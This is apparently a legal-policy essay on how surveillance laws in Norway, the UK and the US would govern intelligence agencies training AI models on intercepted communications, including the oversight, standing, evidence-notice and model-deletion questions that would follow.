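The EOS Committee, which parliament appoints to oversee the intelligence services, must check that the service uses test data only for technical support. The committee has unhindered access to the software and logs of the cable system. If it thinks the service is breaking the law, it can ask the Oslo District Court to stop the activity and have unlawfully obtained information deleted. The court could presumably use its power to stop an activity to bar the service from using a model, even if the judges doubted that the model contained any information.

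In its *Annual report for 2025* (2026), the EOS Committee criticized the service for unlawful testing. Staff had mistakenly run a test collection on real data from the cables instead of simulated data. The test looked for messages to or from an email address that the service had set up itself, and it collected nothing. The committee did not consider the breach serious. Norwegian overseers therefore treat testing on real communications as needing its own legal basis, even when it harms nobody.

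A more serious case concerned email subject lines. The service may store metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the contents of messages only in a targeted way and with a court's permission. The EOS Committee discovered that the service had been storing subject lines in bulk with the metadata, and the Committee and the service agreed that subject lines are content. This happened partly because the service had bought software that wasn't designed for its legal requirements.

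There is no indication that anyone trained a model on those subject lines, but the case shows how an agency can accidentally put unlawful material into a training set. Deleting the field from the database would then not be enough. Staff would also need a record of the training data to identify the models trained on that material.

The committee paid particular attention to the service's use of AI in 2025 and devoted its annual conference to AI and oversight, but it reported no findings about training. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) wants the question examined. Its *Evaluering av etterretningstjenesteloven* (2025), a comment on the official evaluation of the act, warns that AI could worsen several of the legal problems it discusses.

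Two developments in 2026 could also matter. In March the justice ministry proposed rules on using police data to test and develop information systems (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv. (testing og utvikling av informasjonssystemer)*, 2026). The government evidently thinks that development should have a written basis in policing too. In July, *Norwegian intelligence law allows mass data collection, publishers tell court* (Newman, 2026) reported that a publishers' group had told European judges that the intelligence act permits disproportionate surveillance and endangers journalists' sources. The case concerns telecommunications companies' duty to assist. If the publishers win, the intelligence service could lose access to some of the traffic from which it takes its test extracts.

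### The United Kingdom: obtaining and examining

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British statute, separates obtaining material from selecting it for examination. To intercept in bulk, an agency needs a warrant from a government minister and the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. Officials may select messages for examination only for the operational purposes specified in the warrant. They generally need a further warrant to select the contents of messages by searching for someone who is in the British Islands.

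Training doesn't fit either category well, because the agency has already obtained the messages and a training run on the whole archive doesn't select any of them for someone to read. That leaves general safeguards, under which an agency may copy intercepts only as far as its authorized purposes require and must destroy the copies when it no longer has grounds to keep them. Those safeguards cover the training files, but they don't require anyone outside the agency to approve a new use of the archive.

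Engineers who check samples and analysts who label examples are examining messages, so they would need to show that one of the warrant's operational purposes covers this. British law therefore puts the tightest control on the stages where somebody reads messages, much as the human-exposure theory would, and regulates the training itself only lightly.

The act mentions development in its rules on targeted warrants. A targeted interception warrant can relate to testing, maintaining or developing interception systems, and a targeted examination warrant can relate to developing systems that select messages for examination. The second kind could allow engineers to read British residents' messages from a bulk archive while building a selection tool. The rules on bulk interception warrants contain no matching provision. Critics can argue that Parliament knew how to authorize development and chose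 not to for bulk intercepts. The government's best reply is that the act requires a warrant for intercepting and selecting messages, and that an agency needs no extra authority for a step that involves neither.

British agencies have certainly trained models, though not necessarily on intercepts. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the act for the government in 2023. In a debate that July, he said the agencies had for many years used machine learning to translate languages, process audio and pick out interesting information from huge datasets, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). He said engineers could also train models on labeled images to detect weapons, so that analysts could concentrate on the most promising pictures.

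#### Bulk personal datasets

Some of the training data comes from what the act calls bulk personal datasets. These are collections of information, such as telephone directories or travel records, about many people, most of whom are of no intelligence interest. GCHQ, the British interception agency, used such datasets to build a search model that finds related words in English and a foreign language at the same time. It then applied the model to other data it held under warrants.

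An agency that wants to keep or examine such a dataset normally needs a warrant under Part 7 of the act, again issued by a minister with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. At MI5, the domestic security service, getting a new warrant typically took more than three months between 2018 and 2023. This frustrated data scientists, who sometimes had to wait for permission to use standard training data that any company could download publicly. The agencies argued for lighter rules on the grounds that engineers building a model are interested in patterns across the whole dataset and are not looking anyone up.

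In 2024, the UK Parliament created less strict rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of an agency can authorize keeping and examining such a dataset, and a Judicial Commissioner normally approves either the dataset or the category it belongs to. This makes it easier to train on published text, but not much easier to train on an archive of private messages, whose writers plainly expect privacy.

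Part 7 wouldn't normally apply to that archive anyway, even though the archive looks like a bulk personal dataset because most of the people in it are of no interest to the agency. The act exempts datasets obtained under its other warrants, so bulk intercepts remain under the interception rules. The exemption spares an agency from getting two warrants for the same messages. It also means that an agency needs specific approval to keep a set of travel records for training, but may be able to rely on the original interception warrant for private messages it already holds.

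GCHQ trained its search model on one kind of data and used it on another, and each kind had its own authorization. This is harmless if the model retains only information about language. But if a model also retained facts about the people in the first dataset, an analyst authorized to examine only the second could learn those facts without examining the first.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office oversees the agencies with help from a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts, which Anderson recommended in 2016. He told the Lords that both the agencies and their overseers were alert to the ethical problems of AI. Such a panel may be best placed to test whether a model has memorized messages, although the statute doesn't specifically require this test before an agency uses a model.

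### What each law would allow the agency to keep

| Country | Is development a named purpose? | Who approves it? | How long may the agency keep the data? | Is there a rule for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, for intercepts already collected | The Prime Minister, after the CNCTR's opinion | Up to five years after collection | None specifically |
| Sweden | Yes, as a reason to intercept | The government directs the work and a court permits the interception | No fixed period in the signals act | None specifically |
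| Norway | Yes, through test extracts and a broader task of developing capabilities | The head of the service, for test extracts | 14 days for extracts, 15 years or more for other bulk data | Analyses of test data may stay if nobody can link them to individuals |
| United Kingdom | Only for targeted warrants | A minister and a Judicial Commissioner | As long as an authorized purpose requires | None specifically |

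The agency in the worked example would have the clearest authority in France, if it wanted a translation model and most of its messages were less than five years old. It would also face the clearest limits there, because it would need the Prime Minister's approval and could not use the stored messages to monitor anyone. In Norway, it could not build the model from test extracts alone, and would have to persuade the overseers that developing technology justifies using its other archives. In Sweden and the United Kingdom, it could reasonably argue that existing powers cover the training, but neither country has a provision written for using old bulk intercepts this way.

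In any of the four countries, an agency would find it harder to justify a model that answers questions about people as development. It would have a stronger case for the model as ordinary intelligence work, but then the rules on search terms, court permits or operational purposes would apply. Those rules apply to the messages, so if an analyst could get the same information from the model's weights, a court would have to decide whether the model's answer still counts as material from the interception.

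## What oversight would follow from each answer?

In France, the Prime Minister must approve any development program that uses old intercepts, while in the United Kingdom a minister and a Judicial Commissioner approve the original warrant. No U.S. statute appears to say who must approve training on intercepts, so the amount of oversight depends on how courts or Congress classify the training. Courts could hold that training is a search or seizure, that only prompting is a search, or that neither is. Congress could also regulate training as a separate act, whatever the Constitution requires. The table shows the oversight that the agency in the worked example would probably face in each case.

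| | Training is a search or seizure | Only prompting is a search | Neither is a search | Congress regulates training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | A judge, probably on the FISC | A judge, or an official under court-approved rules | The agency's own lawyers and officials | Whoever the statute names |
| When? | Before training | Before the prompt, or before the analyst reads the answer | Before training, if internal rules say so | Before training or before first use |
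| On what showing? | Probable cause for each American, or a reasonable program | Probable cause, or a factual basis for the prompt | An authorized purpose | Possibly a need for the data and a test for memorization |
| What must the agency record? | The contents of the training set and the test results | The prompt, the reason and the answer | Mostly what it decides to keep | What the statute lists |
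| Who can challenge it? | Americans with messages in the training set, if they find out | Americans whose messages an answer exposes, if they find out | Almost nobody outside the government | Anyone the statute allows to sue, within constitutional limits |
| What does it cost intelligence work? | A great deal with individual warrants, much less with program review | Delay on some prompts | Little at first | Some delay and paperwork |

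### If training is a search or seizure

The agency would need a judge's approval before its engineers copied the 200,000 messages into the training set. Under the strictest rule, it would need a separate warrant or FISA order for each American. If every message involved a different American, the FISC, at its 2023 rate of 352 individual orders a year, would need:

200,000 / 352 ≈ 568 years

If each American in the archive had fifty messages there, as the supplier does, the archive would include 4,000 Americans and the orders would take about eleven years.

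A FISA order requires probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power, so appointing more judges would not solve the problem. Goitein (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee for the Brennan Center, explained that for Americans this generally means potential involvement in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism. Most people who have emailed a foreign target have no such involvement. The agency would also have to identify each of them, so its staff would end up studying messages that nobody would have seen during the training run.

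The agency could avoid all this by removing the Americans' messages, which make up 2 percent of its data. But software that recognized 95 percent of them would leave 10,000 in the training set. Unless courts tolerated such errors, the agency would still need a legal basis for using the messages the software missed.

The government would probably rely on the foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. The leading case is *In re Directives* (2008), in which Yahoo challenged orders under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that the government needed no warrant for surveillance that served national security and targeted foreign powers or their agents abroad. The court still had to decide whether the surveillance was reasonable, so it weighed the government's interest against the intrusion, taking the safeguards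 into account. If a court extended the exception to fine-tuning, it would ask whether the training program as a whole was reasonable, without requiring probable cause against each American.

*In re Directives* would only partly help the agency. When the judges upheld the incidental collection, they mentioned the government's assurance that it did not maintain a database of incidentally collected information about Americans who were not targets. A training set with 200,000 such messages is hard to reconcile with that assurance. The government can answer that courts have since upheld incidental collection under Section 702 knowing that agencies store the messages, although those courts were not considering training.

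A judge reviewing the program would probably want to know why the agency needed the Americans' messages, how thoroughly it had tried to remove them, whether the model could reproduce any of them, and who would use it. Training could well be reasonable for a translation model that passed a memorization test. The agency would have to explain why a model that answers questions about people should learn what individual Americans wrote.

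This review need not be slow. Rules for training could go into the yearly package of Section 702 procedures. When the court appoints outside advisers, it normally must rule within sixty days, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). An agency that trains a few models a year could plan around a two-month wait. But no court is responsible for reviewing training on intercepts collected under Executive Order 12333, so Congress would have to assign that review to one.

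### If only prompting is a search

The agency could then fine-tune on all 10 million messages without going to a judge, subject to the minimization rules. The analyst could also freely use the model to translate slang. But to ask about the supplier by name, she would need a warrant if courts followed Judge DeArcy Hall, or at least a justification that makes the search reasonable if they followed only the Second Circuit.

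A bill before Congress, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, shows what a warrant rule might look like. Officials could run a query about an American, but they would need a warrant, a FISA order or an emergency authorization to read the contents of the messages it returned. The bill makes exceptions for imminent threats to life, consent and defensive cybersecurity. The rule would cover anyone in the United States and U.S. persons abroad. According to the U.S. Senate record, Ron Wyden introduced the bill on March 12 with two Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis, and a fellow Democrat, Elizabeth Warren.

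Several of the bill's details suit AI systems. The bill defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve information by "manual or automated means", including from a subset of what the agency collected. Agencies would have to record every term and attribute each automated query to the employee who was its "proximate cause". If the analyst's AI agent ran forty searches, the agency would log all forty under her name.

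It is less clear whether the bill would cover an answer from a model's weights. A memorized email is arguably still a subset of the collected information, but a conclusion that the supplier is close to bankruptcy is not obviously one. The bill requires a warrant only if the query uses a term associated with an American or if a significant purpose of the query is to find information about one. If the analyst asked who supplies the network and the model named the supplier, she could probably read the answer without a warrant, but she would need one if she next asked what else the supplier had been doing.

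The burden would depend on how many answers the rule covered. Goitein says the government ran more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024. The 5,000 analysts in the earlier example together received 2,000 answers a day containing such information, so they would pass that number in a week. Courts could not issue warrants at that rate, so the agency would have to block most of those answers or design the model to leave out Americans' information.

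Monitoring would be expensive too. According to PCLOB, ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to set up near-real-time monitoring of its Section 702 systems within a year. Checking a model's answers as it produces them would probably be harder than checking typed search terms.

### If neither is a search

The Constitution would then add nothing to the existing rules. The FISC would still review the minimization procedures for Section 702 intercepts. But if the 10 million messages came from bulk collection abroad, agency lawyers could approve the fine-tuning once they had found an authorized purpose and checked the Attorney General's guidelines, and no American whose messages were used would learn of it.

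An agency might not have a full record of its training data. A 2023 law, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, comes close to requiring one. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the law directs the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum standards for documenting "imputed, augmented, or synthetic data" used to train the agencies' models. Imputed data fills in missing values, augmented data consists of altered versions of real examples, and synthetic data is artificial. An intercepted email is none of these, so an agency could document every artificial message in its training set and leave 10 million real ones undocumented.

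Other parts of the law could be more useful. The Director must specify how agencies should audit models and what documents they should give the auditors. The Director must also set conditions for retraining or retiring models based on their performance, and for testing them against attacks on privacy. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official the Director chooses, must set testing standards that cover "lawfulness" in common uses such as machine translation. An administration could use these powers to require a list of training sources and a memorization test, but the law does not clearly compel it to. The law also leaves both the rules and their enforcement inside the executive branch.

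The agency would save time and money at first. But if a court later ruled the training unlawful, the agency might have to withdraw a model that thousands of analysts relied on, without good enough records to build a lawful replacement quickly.

### How strong are the present overseers?

The FISC hears mainly from the government, but it can appoint outside advisers (amici curiae) to argue the other side. Since 2024 it has had to appoint at least one for every Section 702 certification, unless it finds this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. PCLOB found that the court had appointed at least one each time through the 2025 certifications. The advisers have had some effect. In 2025 they warned that intelligence collected on drug trafficking could expose more information about Americans when the NSA helped vet foreign travelers. The court addressed the concern, and the government further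 limited what the NSA could pass on.

Goitein is less impressed, pointing out that the 2024 law also limited the issues these advisers may address and favored former government personnel in choosing them. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would let the advisers see the FISC's classified case law and raise concerns the court had not asked about. According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, this part follows an amendment the Senate passed 77 to 19 in 2020. Even with these powers, an adviser could object to a training run only after learning about it.

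Twelve congressional leaders and senior committee members may now attend the court's proceedings and send up to two staff members each. But the Justice Department's procedures, issued in November 2024, bar observers from taking notes, restrict what they may tell colleagues and exclude them when protected information comes up. Staff must accept the procedures to attend, although members need not. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to the restrictions in November 2025.

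PCLOB is in the worst condition. In early 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, Ed Felten, Travis LeBlanc and Sharon Bradford Franklin, without accusing them of wrongdoing. A federal trial judge held that the president could dismiss members only for cause, and the government appealed (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Swire Submits Amicus Brief*). The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* urged the appeals court to side with the two members whose dismissal was at issue.

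According to EPIC (2025), the board needs at least three active members for a quorum. The board's April 2026 report lists only one, Beth Williams, and staff published it under a policy for periods without a quorum. The staff had access to classified material and agency briefings, so the report is good evidence of how the government runs the program. It doesn't show that a full, bipartisan board would have agreed with its conclusions.

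The staff judged that an FBI filter function had probably posed minimal privacy risks, because its results would usually have overlapped heavily with those of the original search. They published this on April 2, about two weeks after the secret FISC ruling that reportedly ordered agencies to redesign such tools. The staff had reviewed only procedures approved through 2025, so they may not have been considering the same facts as the court. The public can read the staff's assessment but not the court's reasons for concern.

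Internal oversight, such as the coordination with ODNI that the 2024 interim guidance calls for, also depends on who leads it. In spring 2026, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official whom Sledge calls a loyalist, to lead ODNI for a short time, and Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed. Many lawmakers evidently doubted that the agencies' written rules would protect Americans regardless of who was in charge.

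### If Congress regulates training as a separate act

Congress could require approval for training without waiting for a court to decide whether the training is a search. It could, for example, adopt Feldman's safe harbor or a version of the French system, though the proposals now before Congress are more modest.

One bill does deal with AI by name. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026) on April 27. Within 120 days of its passage, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would have to report every use of AI with access to raw FISA intercepts. For each system, the report would describe:

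- its purpose, testing and human review
- who developed, trained or modified it
- the data used to train or fine-tune it
- any FISC orders or opinions about it

The report would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees and to the presiding judges of the FISC and its review court, with an unclassified version for the public.

Before giving any future system access to raw FISA intercepts, the same two officials would have to notify these recipients and assess whether the use was lawful. In the worked example, someone outside the executive branch would then know about the model before training began, assuming that feeding messages into a model gives it "access" to them. That reading seems natural, but an agency could argue that "access" means the ability to search an archive. The bill would then not cover a fine-tuned model that runs without an archive. Adding the words "including for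 training" would remove the doubt.

The U.S. Senate bill would require the agency to give notice but not to get approval. It sets no waiting period, so the agency could start training the same day it sends notice. The bill wouldn't require the agency to remove the Americans' messages, test for memorization or delete an unlawful model. It covers only FISA intercepts, so it leaves out the bulk collection that would be most useful for learning a dialect. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Schiff introduced it.

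The Government Surveillance Reform Act would do much more to restrict surveillance but wouldn't regulate training directly. According to the U.S. Senate summary, its querying rules would also cover intercepts under Executive Order 12333, but a query would still require the use of terms, so training on a whole archive would probably fall outside the definition. Agencies would have to destroy most information about Americans within five years of collection, instead of five years after the certification expires. Engineers would have less time to use the messages, but this wouldn't settle what happens to a model already trained on them. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to publish an estimate of how many Americans' communications Section 702 collects, which would replace the made-up figure of one in fifty.

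The Just Security essay supports this bill but says Congress must also address language models. At a minimum, it calls for agencies to disclose how they train their models, how well the models perform and how they affect Americans, and to show that the rules on retention, masking and querying still work when analysts use a model. The second requirement would add more than Schiff's bill does. An agency whose model had memorized thousands of emails could satisfy a disclosure rule by reporting that fact, but it would have to do something about those emails to show that the retention rules still worked.

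A statute could combine these ideas without delaying intelligence work much. It might require an agency to notify the FISC sixty days before training, list the messages used, remove those that software can identify as Americans', and test the model for memorization before anyone uses it. In the example, the agency would lose about 2 percent of its data and two months. It would also have to keep the list as secure as the archive, since the list would show whom the agency had intercepted.

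### The case against new limits

The government and its supporters argue that Section 702 is already valuable, lawful and closely supervised. PCLOB's staff make the fullest recent version of this case. They say the program contributes to a large share of the President's Daily Brief and has helped to capture terrorists, defend infrastructure against cyberattacks and intercept drugs. They also say that queries about Americans have helped to avert threats to life, and that they know of no comparable program in U.S. history with more privacy protections.

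They also have evidence that the existing rules are working. Between April and November 2024, 98.5 percent of the FBI's U.S.-person queries complied with the querying procedures. Each of these queries now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterward. The FBI can see raw messages from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets. Goitein replies that the compliance rate leaves out queries the FBI failed to track.

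More rules could also discourage agents from running useful searches. Government officials told the staff that the administrative burden, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for mistakes may have contributed to the fall in FBI queries, and the staff worry that agents could miss threats. But the FBI's queries about politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, even though these require special approval. This suggests agents will still run searches under strict rules when they see a reason to.

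Supporters can add that training a model may reduce the number of private messages analysts read, and that an agency forbidden to use its own archive may have no other source of spoken dialect. Delay could matter in a crisis if analysts suddenly needed to translate a language that no existing model handled well. These are good reasons to allow an emergency exception and to set looser rules for translation models than for models that answer questions about people.

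The program's share of the President's Daily Brief is weaker support for this argument. It measures the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which none of the rules on training would stop. It doesn't show that training on Americans' emails makes a model noticeably better. The burden on FBI agents is a better argument against reviewing every prompt than against reviewing a few training runs a year.

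Supporters also have allies in both parties. Sledge reported that in November 2026, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress took office.

### Why courts might never decide

Someone who sues must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly communicated with likely targets abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government would intercept their messages. He added that they could not create an injury by spending money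 to avoid surveillance.

The supplier would find it even harder to challenge the fine-tuning. She would have to show that the agency had intercepted her emails, kept them and included them in the training set, and that this had harmed her. A membership inference test might prove that her emails were in the training data, but she would need access to the model to run it, and the model is secret.

Alito answered the objection that nobody could ever challenge the program by pointing to three other routes to court. None of them works well for training:

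- The FISC reviews the government's procedures, but it can't assess a training run that the government hasn't disclosed.
- A communications company can contest an order to assist, as Yahoo did in *In re Directives*. An agency that trains a model on its own computers sends no company an order.
- A criminal defendant must receive notice if the government uses evidence from the surveillance, but a model can make it hard to tell where evidence came from.

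Secrecy can end a case even if the plaintiff has standing. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for judges to review surveillance material in private does not displace the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would make that procedure apply even after the government claims the privilege.

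The bill would also recognize an injury in cases about "acquisition, copying, querying, retention, access or use" of intercepts, according to the U.S. Senate summary. Copying and use plainly include training. The plaintiff would need a reasonable basis to believe that the government was violating her rights, or would have to communicate foreign intelligence information regularly with people abroad and take reasonable steps to avoid surveillance. Courts might not accept this injury in every case, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot grant standing by statute to someone who has suffered no concrete harm.

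#### When is evidence "derived from" surveillance?

FISA requires the government to notify a defendant before using evidence "obtained or derived from" surveillance of his communications. The government assured the Supreme Court in *Clapper* that defendants would receive this notice. It later emerged that the Justice Department had not been giving notice when Section 702 surveillance had only led investigators to other evidence. The department changed its practice in 2013, and Hasbajrami then received his belated notice.

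Suppose prosecutors charge the supplier with illegal exports. If the model reproduced one of her emails and they want to show it to the jury, the email is evidence obtained from the interception. If the model's output indicated that her company was close to bankruptcy, and this led the FBI to subpoena her bank records, the records are probably derived from her emails. But prosecutors might argue that the connection was too remote, or that investigators would have found the records anyway. If the information about the bankruptcy came only from foreigners' emails, she might have no right to notice.

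The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require notice whenever the government would not originally have had the evidence "but for" FISA collection, even if the connection was remote or investigators later obtained the evidence another way. The government would therefore have to give notice about the bank records if her emails had produced the model's answer. Comparing the model with a version trained without her emails could show whether they did.

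A model's general skills are harder to classify. If the FBI records a call under an ordinary criminal warrant and the model translates it, the government already had the call, so the translation is probably not derived from FISA surveillance in any useful sense. But if a classifier trained on the archive picks out an email that nobody would otherwise have noticed, the evidence depends on FISA collection, even though no single person's messages made the difference and the defendant's own may have had no measurable effect. A literal "but for" test might require notice in every prosecution that used the classifier, and agencies might respond by denying criminal investigators access to such models.

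### Suppressing evidence and deleting a model

A defendant who learned of the training could ask the judge to suppress the evidence. Judges would often deny the request under the good-faith rule, as happened in Hasbajrami's case. Suppression would help the defendant, but the model would stay in use, and an American who was never charged would get nothing. The useful remedy for her would be an order to stop using the model or to delete it.

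The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo storage app had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

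These settlements show that a U.S. agency already regards model deletion as a workable remedy. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had obtained improperly, and it did not have to prove that the models had memorized anyone's photo or body weight. The same reasoning would apply to a translation model that could not reproduce any of the messages it was trained on, which makes deletion a broader remedy than the law on seizure would support.

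The settlements are weak precedents for intelligence agencies. The companies agreed to them, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused. The FTC also has no authority over the NSA, and an agency that intercepted messages lawfully differs from a company accused of deceiving its customers. If the interception was unauthorized, FISA offers a closer basis for requiring deletion, because it criminalizes using information from electronic surveillance while knowing that the surveillance was unauthorized. A court could plausibly treat continued use of a model trained on such messages as a use of the information, at least if the model had memorized some of it.

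Deletion would be a relatively small burden on the agency in the worked example, which could retrain without the 200,000 messages in about 13 hours. A judge could therefore order deletion even without proof that the model had leaked anything. If only one email was unlawful, letting the agency remove it at the next scheduled retraining would be more proportionate, unless the model could reproduce the email.

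Immediate deletion could, however, destroy evidence another defendant needs to show how the model contributed to the case against him. A judge could order the agency to seal a copy of the model and its training files for litigation and stop using them for anything else. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would make a similar exception to its five-year limit on keeping intercepts. The government could keep material it must preserve for a lawsuit, but only for that purpose, and would have to destroy it afterward.
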